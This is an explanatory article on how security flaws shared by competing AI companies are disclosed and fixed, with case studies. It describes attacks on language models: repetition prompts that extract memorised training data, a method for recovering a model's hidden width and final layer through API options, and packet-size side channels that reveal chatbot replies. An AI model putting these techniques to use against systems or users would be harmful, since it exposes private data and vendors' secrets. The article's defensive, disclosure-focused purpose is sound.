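# How security flaws shared by competing AI companies are reported and fixed

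## How disclosure works when one flaw affects many vendors

Coordinated disclosure, which many people call responsible disclosure, is the practice of telling a product's maker about a security flaw privately, and telling the public only once a fix exists or an agreed deadline has passed. The finder is the person or organisation that discovers and reports the flaw, and the vendor is the company or project that makes the product. Most of the customs developed around cases with one finder and one vendor.

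Competing AI companies sell chatbots, coding assistants and browsing agents with similar designs, built partly from the same open-source code. Someone who finds a flaw in one product may well have found a flaw in its rivals too. The finder then has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how long everyone should keep the flaw secret. This process is called multi-party disclosure, and the software industry had handled such cases for years, sometimes badly, before the first AI chatbots went on sale.

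### One finder and one vendor

Ordinarily, the finder reports the flaw through the vendor's security address or web form, with enough detail for an engineer to reproduce it. The vendor acknowledges the report, tries to confirm the flaw and decides how urgent it is. Many reports go no further because the vendor cannot reproduce the problem or does not consider it a flaw.

If the flaw is real, the vendor's engineers write a fix in private, since a public change to the code would show an attentive attacker where to look. Open-source projects have to prepare for this because their code is public by default. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers to arrange for private patch development and list who may hear early when they set up the process. While the fix is being written, both sides observe an embargo, a period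 in which those who know of the flaw agree not to publish it.

Before the embargo ends, the vendor normally obtains a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability, which lets users track whether they are affected. The vendor then releases the fix with an advisory, and the finder is free to publish an account of the work. Users still have to install the fix, and *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) counts this step as part of the process. The guide comes from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has brokered disclosure between finders and vendors since 1988.

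Many finders set an end date for the embargo, because without one a vendor could put off acting on a report indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the vendor ships a fix within that time, the team withholds the details for 30 days after the fix while users update (Willis, 2025).

### What changes with several vendors

How disclosure works depends largely on how the vendors came to share the flaw. *Multiparty CVD*, a chapter of CERT/CC's guide, distinguishes vertical from horizontal supply chains. In a vertical case, many products contain the same faulty component. One vendor writes the fix, and every vendor downstream has to adopt, test and ship it. In a horizontal case, several vendors have each built the same flaw into their own code, perhaps by following the same badly specified protocol or copying the same tutorial,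 and each must write its own fix. CERT/CC describes horizontal cases as rare and hard. Its example is a set of flaws from 2002 in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, which it still counts among the most complex cases it has coordinated. The horizontal case may be the usual one for rival AI companies, because they write most of their own products but copy one another's designs.

Someone has to work out which vendors a shared flaw affects, and this is often hard for the finder because nobody outside a company can see all the components it uses. The standard guidance is *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. It gives the example of httpoxy, a flaw in a common way for web servers to run programs. People discovered the flaw in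 2001 and rediscovered it many times, but nobody checked the other implementations until 2016, when an exploit was found in real-world use. The flaw then needed 14 separate CVE identifiers.

Even when a reporter knows which vendors to contact, a vendor may have no working way to receive a report. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) studied personal data exposed through links in text messages. When the researchers tried to warn the services responsible, they could not reach 27 domains, and 132 never replied. One provider explained that it had mistaken the email for another scam bug report.

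CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* recommends early notice for vendors who must write a fix, because everyone else waits on them, and later notice for those who only install it. This works well down a vertical supply chain. In a horizontal case, every vendor has a fix to write, so the advice gives no reason to tell one rival before another, and a head start gives one company an advantage over the others.

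The vendors also need a common disclosure date, though they will not all be ready at the same time. CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* gives a rule of thumb that the shortest proposed embargo wins. Everyone accepts the earliest proposed end date and treats later ones as requests for an extension, so an agreement is in force while they negotiate. A fast vendor may still want to publish as soon as its own fix is done. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing* points out that vendors will need to coordinate again, and that one that keeps releasing early will probably be left out of the next case.

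Early release matters because, as FIRST warns vendors, publishing a fix can disclose the same vulnerability in other vendors' components. An attacker can compare the old version with the new, see what changed, and try the same attack on a competitor's product. The competitor may not notice the flaw first. FIRST gives the example of a weakness in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. One DNS server had a defence against it in 1999, and people stressed its importance on public mailing lists, but many other servers lacked it until a practical attack appeared in 2008.

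### The guidance from FIRST and CERT/CC

FIRST wrote its guidelines with the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration because existing international standards dealt mainly with cases involving one finder and one vendor. The guidelines recommend six practices. The first is for vendors to build processes and relationships before they need them, by publishing a disclosure policy and knowing their peers, which FIRST defines as vendors at the same level of the supply chain. The guidelines also say that all parties should communicate clearly, including by acknowledging every message, and build trust, partly by avoiding legal threats, which discourage research. They should also limit how long users are exposed, respond quickly if the flaw becomes public early, and bring in a coordinator when that would help.

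A coordinator is a third party that passes the report to the affected vendors and helps them agree on timing. CERT/CC lists the usual reasons to involve one as an inexperienced or overstretched finder, a dispute, or a large number of vendors. Historically, CERT/CC held a separate conversation with each vendor. That keeps the information contained, but the coordinator easily becomes a bottleneck, and some of the larger cases have needed conference calls and other shared channels.

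FIRST describes a compromise for cases where a flaw seems impossible to keep secret. The finder or vendor announces that the flaw exists and when details will follow, without saying what it is. Project Zero began a trial of a similar policy in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the vendor, the product and the deadline. Willis explains that companies downstream of a fix often take a long time to adopt it, and that with early public notice they know to watch for it.

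All of this is voluntary, and it is weakest between competitors. FIRST says that a vendor might withhold information from its peers for "perceived competitive advantage". To prevent this, it advises vendors to cooperate on security to protect their shared customers, which is sensible but gives a reluctant company no particular reason to comply.

### How large an embargo can get

Any vendor that learns of a flaw could leak it. If each of n parties independently leaks with probability p, the chance that none leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. CERT/CC uses p = 0.1% in its calculation. The table compares the results for that value with those for the more pessimistic assumption that p = 2%.

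| Parties who know | Chance of a leak at p = 0.1% | Chance of a leak at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 30 | 3% | 45% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

Disclosing a single flaw can involve more than a thousand parties. When a flaw in the logging library Log4j became known in 2021, CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors and was fairly sure it had missed some.

These assumptions are crude. Nobody has measured p, and it surely differs between a company with a practised security team and one that has never handled a secret report. Leaks are also not independent, since one careless message on a shared channel can expose everybody. The formula also leaves out time. If each party's 2% risk applies to each month rather than the whole embargo, a three-month embargo brings the risk of a leak to about 17% for 3 parties and 84% for 30. This is why CERT/CC advises shorter embargoes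 for larger cases.

The formula also leaves out the harm of not telling a vendor. Excluding a vendor removes one possible source of a leak, but its users then face a public flaw with no fix on the day of publication. At p = 2%, adding a fourth party to a group of three raises the risk of a leak by just under two percentage points. That increase is small compared with the near-certain exposure of a large company's customers, and the number of firms with leading AI models is much nearer to 3 than to 30. On these numbers, the risk of a leak is a poor reason to exclude a major rival, though it is a better reason not to tell every small company that has built a product on one of these firms' models.

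An embargo can also fail because an outsider finds the same flaw. CERT/CC's guide describes documented cases of independent discovery as relatively rare, but AI systems that search code for flaws have put that in doubt. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that six weeks after the AI company Anthropic launched a project to search for flaws with its Mythos model, it and its partners had found 23,019 in more than 1,000 open-source projects. They had confirmed over 1,500 of the most serious, and almost 100 had patches.

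Stanley (2026), a maintainer who coordinates reports for several large open-source projects under embargoes of at most 90 days, told the oss-security mailing list in April that the process was "bursting at the seams". Stanley was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivial for others to find, and to give up on embargoes for such reports. In May, Coopersmith (2026) replied in the thread, pointing to Linux kernel and DNS server maintainers who seemed to agree.

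The possibility of rediscovery strengthens the case for telling more vendors. Suppose there is a 30% chance (an invented figure) that an outsider finds the flaw during the embargo. The chance that the secret gets out is then 34% with 3 parties and 62% with 30. Telling the larger group is still riskier, but by a factor of less than two, compared with more than seven without rediscovery. If the secret is likely to get out anyway, keeping the list short helps less and acting quickly becomes more important.

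### Trojan Source

Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, security researchers at the University of Cambridge, kept unusually good records of one such disclosure. In 2021 they found that invisible formatting characters could make computer code look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer read it differently. The attack, which they called Trojan Source, worked on most programming languages, and most code editors and code-hosting sites gave no warning. Many organisations received a report of the flaw at about the same time, and *Talking Trojan* (Boucher and Anderson, 2022) treats this as a natural experiment. It compares firms with non-profit projects, and organisations that handled reports themselves with those that paid an outside platform to do it.

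*Trojan Source*, the researchers' paper on the attack, reports that they contacted nineteen companies and organisations, starting on 25 July 2021, and set a 99-day embargo. In September they asked CERT/CC for help. It accepted the case the same day, opened a private discussion board for the vendors and brought in three more. Two weeks before publication, the researchers wrote to a closed mailing list for operating-system security teams, which accepts embargoes of no more than 14 days.

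All nineteen confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to a patch. *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, a later post on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, reports more positively that most of the affected teams took action, though some needed prodding. Part of the trouble was that recipients tended to close a report at once if it did not resemble a flaw they already knew. The outside platforms replied quickly but were prone to this, and the solution was to insist that an employee of the client company look at the report. Companies that ran their own intake also stalled or ignored reports, so neither arrangement was clearly better.

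Vendors could also disagree about who should fix the flaw, because either the programming language or the code editor could block the attack. The Rust team changed its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, to reject the suspicious characters. The Java team said the flaw was a problem for code editors. GitHub, the code-hosting site, added a warning banner.

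Eleven of the nineteen vendors ran bug bounties, programmes in which a vendor pays for reports of flaws under terms it sets, and five paid, at an average of $2,246. But vendors typically pay nothing for a flaw that reaches them through CERT/CC. A finder who wants the money therefore does better to report to each paying vendor separately and bring in CERT/CC late, which leaves vendors without a bounty less time to prepare. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) calls this misalignment of incentives potentially dangerous.

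The embargo was not fully kept. A scan of public code on GitHub found two instances of recipients testing the attack openly before the release date. Two out of nineteen is about 10%, five times the 2% in the illustration above, though this is a single case. The two researchers still published on 1 November as planned. The list of recipients was also incomplete. It left out the makers of the programming language Julia, who learned of the attack when it was published and blocked it then, later than they could have with advance notice.

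Boucher and Anderson had earlier used similar character tricks to mislead machine-learning systems that process language, such as translators and hate-speech filters, and had told four suppliers. When they gave a talk on the two disclosures in 2022, only Google had acted, though according to Light Blue Touchpaper, Microsoft was by then working on a fix. The post suggests that the response was limited because retraining a large model is slow and expensive, data scientists do not share programmers' patching habits, and the press took less interest than in the software flaw.

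The comparison is suggestive but not a fair one. Four suppliers is a very small sample, and the pair approached them differently, through personal contacts rather than bounty programmes, which they did not expect to accept machine-learning flaws. Some of the gap may come from the lack of CVEs, a coordinator and a public deadline, rather than from anything specific to AI.

### Why AI products share flaws, and why the fixes differ

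Architecture is one of three things rival AI products have in common that can give them the same flaw. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. Because none of them firmly separates the two, all are somewhat vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in the material it processes.

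AI companies can also share a flaw because they use the same code. They run their models on many of the same open-source libraries and connect them to outside tools through the same protocols. A bug in this shared code is a conventional vertical case, in which one project writes the fix and many companies wait to install it.

Models from different vendors can also share flaws because of how they are trained. Developers use overlapping text from the web and similar methods for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, so their models tend to have similar weak spots. An input that gets past one model's safeguards will often work on another, which makes it a transferable flaw. There may be no faulty line of code behind it. CERT/CC faced an early version of this problem when it published a note on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Every classifier trained by gradient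 descent, the standard method, can be fooled by inputs built for the purpose. CERT/CC asks whom it should have told, since the inventors of the method had no products to repair and there was no list of everyone who used it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise concluded that flaws in machine learning are often fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws.

Two companies with the same flaw may not be able to fix it in the same way. A company that hosts its model changes it on its own servers, for all users at once and without announcement. This is fast and gives attackers no patch to analyze, but outsiders also have no version number to check, so a finder may have to repeat the attack to learn whether anything has changed.

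A company that releases its model for download can post a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines, and some of those will stay in use for years. If one company hosts its model and a rival offers its own for download, a common publication date protects the first company's users far better than the second's, and extending the embargo will not eliminate that difference.

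Some flaws have no complete fix in either setting. The vendor can only apply a mitigation, a change that makes the flaw harder to exploit but doesn't necessarily remove its cause, such as an input filter or further training. FIRST reasonably counts this as remediation, but doing so makes it less clear when an embargo should end. If an attack still succeeds one time in twenty against two competitors' systems, one company may announce that it has dealt with the report while the other keeps working and asks for more time. A deadline set in days at least ends the embargo at the same time for both.

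## Researchers at one AI company report flaws in rivals' models, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, two research teams of mostly Google DeepMind staff found flaws in the language models of OpenAI, a direct competitor of Google. Both teams reported the flaws privately before publishing and adopted the 90-day embargo used in software security. The first attack worked only on ChatGPT, though it exploited a weakness common to all language models. The second worked on both OpenAI's and Google's models, so most of the second team worked for an affected vendor.

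### Memorised training data in ChatGPT

A language model learns from a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and memorises some of it word for word. If that text is private, a user who can make the model reproduce it can expose private information. Developers further train chatbots to act as helpful assistants and decline some requests, and in 2023 this seemed to keep ChatGPT from reproducing the text it had learned from. With the usual extraction method, only about 0.02% of its output matched known web text.

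On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr, then at Google DeepMind, was working on attacks for another paper when some repetitive prompts made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot. It instead produced text like that of an ordinary web page, some of it copied exactly from its training data. Nasr and his colleagues write in a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, that they did not understand what they had found until 31 July, when they matched long stretches of the output to a public training dataset.

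OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) could not check directly which passages its model had memorised. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, they compared the model's output with nine terabytes of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They chose 50 because news articles newer than the datasets never overlapped with them by more than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. For $200 in queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters, and the output included personal details of dozens of people. They estimated that a bigger budget would yield more than ten times as much.

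The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. It also sent drafts to the developers of the downloadable models in its study, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. The attack on ChatGPT failed on every other commercial model the team tried, but all the models in the study memorised some training data, so the other developers had reason to read the paper too. Nasr and colleagues do not mention getting OpenAI's permission in advance in their account of the disclosure. They held back little, and printed a full transcript of one attack and the 100 longest passages.

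Other people had noticed the same odd behaviour in early August, before OpenAI received the report, and at least one had posted about it on Twitter. None of them realised that the text was training data, so the embargo still kept that fact secret.

By the time the paper came out, OpenAI had begun to block prompts that repeated a single token many times, as Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye* documents. A 404 Media reporter tried the attack for *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* and got a refusal. Within days, ChatGPT was flagging requests to repeat words forever as a violation of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service*.

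In their blog post, the researchers call this kind of change a patch for an exploit, not a fix for the vulnerability. A filter stops one type of prompt, but the model still contains the memorised text, and a different prompt may bring it out. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that undo a model's chatbot training and recover thousands of training examples from commercial models such as ChatGPT. Ninety days was enough time for OpenAI to block the known prompts, but it is doubtful that any deadline would have led to a model that memorises nothing.

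### The hidden width of OpenAI's and Google's models

By 2024, OpenAI and Google no longer published the size or design of their best models, partly for competitive reasons. The second team, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a paying customer could work out a model's hidden width, which tends to rise with its overall size, and copy most of the information in its final layer.

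At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is its hidden width. The final layer multiplies this list by a fixed matrix W, with l rows and h columns, to produce a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width, so the scores cannot all vary independently. LLaMA models, for example, compute 32,000 scores from lists of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on the model.

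Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of two. Its final layer turns the hidden numbers (a, b) into the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b. An outsider who knows none of this sends three prompts and sees only the scores.

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Fourth | 0 | 5 | 5 |

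The third column is twice the first plus the second, and the column for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, so this matrix has rank two, the same as the hidden width.

In general, the outsider collects n outputs in a matrix Q. Since Q = WH, where H contains the n hidden lists, the rank of Q cannot exceed h. If the prompts are varied enough and W has no redundant columns, the rank equals h once n reaches h. The outsider can also recover W from the same outputs, up to an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

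Rounding errors blur the pattern in a real model, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where further outputs added only noise. They measured a width of 2,047 for Pythia 1.4B, an open model whose actual width is 2,048. Their least accurate result was 757 for GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but, they found, effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial interfaces do not show customers the full list of scores. But OpenAI's and Google's interfaces had one option that reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens and another that made chosen tokens more or less likely. A customer could reconstruct the scores by combining the two. Extracting the final layer cost $4 for OpenAI's small ada model and $12 for babbage. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800, and the team estimated that extracting their final layers would cost $2,000 and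 $8,000.

This time the team got OpenAI's approval before running the tests. OpenAI confirmed that the measured widths were correct, and the team then deleted the data. The paper gives the widths of ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048) because OpenAI had retired those models. It omits the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request. The team did not extract that model's final layer because it wanted to keep the weights secure.

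In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team dates the method to 2020. The researchers realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. They tested it in November and notified vendors in December, including some that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack affected them. After the 90 days, Google changed its interface to restrict queries that used the two options together, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. This mitigation made the attack about ten times as expensive but did not rule it out. Anthropic had never let customers adjust the likelihood of individual tokens, so it had nothing to change.

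In CERT/CC's terms this was a horizontal case, so each company had to write its own fix. Google's change could have alerted an attentive attacker to the flaw in OpenAI's interface, but OpenAI changed its interface soon afterwards. The larger risk was probably that someone else would find the flaw independently, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Finlayson and colleagues did so in concurrent work.

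### When the finder is a competitor

The 2024 paper had fourteen authors, of whom nine worked at Google DeepMind and one, Eric Wallace, at OpenAI. Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable too, but all five commercial models in the published results are OpenAI's. Carlini and colleagues explain that they could get advance permission only for these models. This was careful, but it meant that Google's researchers published measurements of a competitor's models and none of their employer's. A vendor that cooperates with such a study can look more vulnerable than one that does not.

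The Google researchers also learned a number that a competitor might want to know, and deleting the data does not make them forget it. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, but other secrets are more valuable, such as the hidden reasoning at issue in a 2026 case.

A company may report a rival's flaw because it hopes rivals will do the same for it, and because its researchers usually want to publish. If its own product has the same flaw, it also cannot explain its fix in public without exposing other companies that are still vulnerable. Microsoft was in this position when it warned competitors about a flaw in streamed chatbot replies.

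A company that finds a flaw in a rival's model may also have reasons to delay reporting it. If its own product has the same flaw, it can fix that product first and then announce that its customers are safe. If not, it loses nothing by leaving a competitor exposed a little longer. In the ChatGPT case, 50 days passed between Nasr's first observation and the report to OpenAI, including 30 after the team understood what it had found. A month is quick for writing up a complicated result, but a vendor cannot tell whether the finder spent that time checking its work or simply delaying the report.

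Publication can also hurt a competitor. In its article on the attack, 404 Media credited Google researchers in the headline and criticised OpenAI in the text for building its business on other people's work. Google had more to gain from the coverage than a university would, though the finding would have drawn attention whoever made it.

Google had already faced complaints of this kind over ordinary software. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) describes the controversy after Google's Project Zero published flaws that Apple and Microsoft, both Google competitors, had not fixed within its 90-day deadline. Google kept the deadline but added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch.

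### Disclosure policies at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

A fixed deadline partly addresses the suspicion that a finder treats rivals more harshly than friends, because every vendor gets the same number of days. Under the *90+30 policy* that Willis described in 2025, Project Zero still had to decide whether to grant a grace period, and often had to negotiate over whether a flaw counted as fixed. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule in *Policy and Disclosure*, under which the team will publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

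The new rule drops the grace period and the extra 30 days for users to install a fix. Silvanovich explains that attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra month gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team ended negotiation partly because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

Vendors told Project Zero that its deadlines could distort their priorities, since engineers might fix the bugs it reported before more serious ones from elsewhere. That is an awkward amount of influence for one competitor to have over another. Project Zero will also still make rare exceptions to its deadlines, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

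OpenAI chose not to set deadlines. It argued in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that its models would find more complex bugs, which might take longer to fix. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, dated 22 September 2025, OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing. It can publish without consent for reasons including active attacks, an unresponsive vendor or a legal requirement. It can also do so when this is essential to protect the rights, security or property of its users, the public or OpenAI itself, and it reserves the right to deviate from the policy.

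A cooperative vendor would probably prefer OpenAI's approach to Project Zero's. When the vendor is a rival, though, OpenAI has to judge whether its competitor has acted diligently, and it may count its own interests as a reason to publish. It generally stays out of bug bounty programmes, which at least removes the financial motive. When OpenAI finds a flaw, it also checks whether it uses the affected software itself. This is sensible, but if competitors use the same component, OpenAI gets a head start on fixing it, and it sets no deadline for telling them.

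Anthropic sets deadlines but leaves more room to adjust them. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days after Project Zero's change, cut Anthropic's 90-day window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Anthropic reasoned that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows a 14-day extension for a vendor making progress. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

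| Policy | Time from report to publication | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, as announced by Silvanovich | 90 days, falling to 60 in 2027 and 30 in 2028 | Serious flaws in software and hardware |
| OpenAI | No fixed period | Other parties' open-source and commercial software |
| Anthropic | 90 days, changing to 30 or 45 in 2027 | Open-source software, and closed-source software with authorisation |

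Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because a minor flaw is as easy for attackers to find as a major one. Anthropic gives serious flaws a shorter deadline and generally accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is, so maintainers have some influence over their own deadlines.

Of the three policies, only Anthropic's has a clause for a pattern that affects many projects at once. The company aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the information and support they need before it publishes. This is close to what FIRST and CERT/CC recommend, though Anthropic does not specify whom it notifies first or how much notice they get.

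A finder can also miss its own deadline for publishing flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Later that month it acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day deadline without publication, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. It makes sense to give overstretched maintainers more time, but a rival that got no such extension would have grounds to complain.

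These deadlines start only when the finder sends a report. Anthropic says it aims to notify vendors as soon as possible, but a company could hold back a discovery for weeks and still comply with its published timetable. It could also choose to look for flaws mainly in its competitors' products.

The three policies concern flaws that a vendor can repair in software or hardware, and they fit the 2024 case better than the 2023 one. The 2024 flaw came from the design of an interface, which engineers could change. Anthropic's policy would cover a similar flaw in a rival's closed service only if Anthropic had authorisation to test it, as Carlini and colleagues had from OpenAI. Memorisation, the 2023 flaw, is a property of the trained model and is much harder to fix. A researcher who found memorisation in a competitor's model today would get little guidance from any of the three policies on when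 to report it or how long to wait.

Anthropic has addressed model behaviour separately, in an undated statement titled *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*. The company proposes that developers tell one another about significant risks in their models and ways to reduce them, and says it is piloting this with other AI labs. It does not name the labs or set deadlines, and it says best practice in this area is unclear.

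## Traffic analysis of streamed chatbot replies, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, three research teams found ways to learn what people were asking AI services without breaking any encryption. Each team used a side channel, meaning that information leaked through the size or timing of data rather than its content. The flaws affected many competing companies at once because the companies had made similar choices to keep their products fast. Each company had to write its own fix, as with the hidden-width flaw.

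### How packet sizes reveal word lengths

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. Most chatbots stream the reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready, so that users can start reading immediately. The reply travels under TLS, the encryption behind the padlock symbol in a web browser. TLS hides what a message contains but not how long it is. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship as

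size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the ciphertext is the encrypted message, the plaintext is the original and C is a small constant. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can see the size of every packet and subtract the constant.

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, a blog post from March 2024, gives an example from a streamed reply about Portugal. The packet for the token "Port" was 95 bytes long and the packet for "ug" was 93, so the constant overhead was 91 bytes. If a chatbot with the same overhead replied "I need more details about your rash.", an eavesdropper would see the sizes in the bottom row.

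| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, including the space before a word | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Packet size in bytes | 92 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 92 |

Some services resend the whole reply so far with each new token. For these, the eavesdropper subtracts each packet's size from the next one's to get the same list of token lengths.

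The lengths alone do not determine the words, since "some" fits the third position as well as "more". *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024), the source of the rash example, also gives the example of "She has a ... and a ...", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun missing. English has enough such nouns to complete the sentence in nearly 800,000 ways.

### The token-length attack and the first fixes

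Weiss and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, used a language model to narrow down the possibilities. They trained it on GPT-4's replies to turn a list of lengths into the kind of sentence GPT-4 would write. One version guessed the opening of a reply, and a second guessed each later part, using the previous guess as context. This was easier because chatbots started many replies with stock phrases.

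Weiss and colleagues reported reconstructing 27% of replies accurately and inferring the topic of 53%. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success. In the preprint, the corresponding figures were 29% and 55%, measured on the opening of each reply, and the topic figure fell to 38% for whole replies. The team counted a guess as a success if another model rated its meaning as similar enough to the original, so a guess about foods for weight loss counted when the real reply was about foods for mental focus. On topics unlike those in the training data, the success rate fell from 53% to 28%.

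The attack also worked on real traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft. It identified the topic of about 38% of ChatGPT's replies in a web browser, but only 18% of replies sent through OpenAI's programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs. The team trained a new version of the attack model for Microsoft's Copilot, which obscured the lengths of the first two tokens, again using only GPT-4's replies. The researchers took this version's success as evidence that different assistants write alike, but Copilot also ran on GPT-4, so the result is little evidence of how well the attack would work on an unrelated model.

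The Ben-Gurion University preprint lists nine vendors as vulnerable to traffic analysis, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Cloudflare, and three more as possibly vulnerable. Google's assistant was the exception among the chatbots, according to the article *Hackers can read private AI-assistant chats even though they're encrypted*.

Weiss and colleagues began contacting the vendors on 1 February 2024, through bug bounty programmes or other private channels, and published on 14 March, 42 days later. Most vendors acknowledged the flaw and patched it within a month. Several asked for advice, and the researchers checked whether their defences worked. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid bounties. Anthropic, Perplexity, Writesonic and CKSource did not respond to six weeks of repeated messages.

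Six weeks is a short embargo compared with the 90 days that Google's researchers had allowed OpenAI. It was long enough for the vendors that answered, and waiting longer for those that didn't would have left every vendor's users uninformed. But Anthropic's customers then faced a published attack with no sign of a fix, and the researchers do not mention asking a coordinator such as CERT/CC to try to reach the company another way.

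The team suggested that vendors add random padding to each message, send tokens in larger groups, or send the whole reply at once. Cloudflare chose padding and added a field called "p", filled with a random number of characters, to every streamed message. The customer's software ignores this field. Cloudflare's engineers reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied widely with other prompts and models. They still thought the risk justified the fix.

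Cloudflare also added padding to every streamed reply that passed through its gateway, which relays requests between customers and AI companies. Customers could therefore get some protection when using a competitor's model before the competitor had fixed the flaw. The padding covers only the connection between Cloudflare and the customer, which is the connection an eavesdropper on the customer's own network would observe.

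### Whisper Leak

Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or, two researchers at Microsoft, began work on a broader attack in January 2025. Their attack detects only whether a conversation is about one chosen topic and does not try to reconstruct replies, so it can work even when a vendor groups tokens together and the eavesdropper cannot recover individual token lengths. This reveals less, but it could be enough for a government that wants to know who is asking about a protest.

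The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as a stand-in for a sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each one 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, sent once each, and recorded the size and timing of the encrypted packets in the replies. They added random extra spaces to the questions to keep the services from reusing stored work, which would have changed the timings. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic, holding back 20 of the 100 versions to test whether the classifiers could recognise new wording. They repeated the process for 28 models, training separate classifiers for each.

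They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall, and the measure averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and McDonald and Bar Or put random guessing at 50%.

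The table gives the best score for each model, grouped by the company that hosted it.

| Provider | Models tested | Best scores | Month of reported fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2 | 99.9–100.0% | September 2025 |
| xAI | 2 | 99.0–99.9% | August 2025 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 99.0–99.1% | None named |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 98.3–99.4% | None named |
| Groq | 2 | 97.6–99.7% | None named |
| Lambda | 2 | 97.7–97.8% | None named |
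| OpenAI | 4 | 97.1–98.9% | August 2025 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 76.9–99.9% | October 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 91.2% | None named |
| Google | 3 | 81.9–84.0% | None named |
| Amazon | 2 | 71.2–77.5% | None named |

McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%. Their results show 12 above 98%, one at 98.0% and four between 97% and 98%, so 17 scored above 97%. The difference hardly affects the conclusion.

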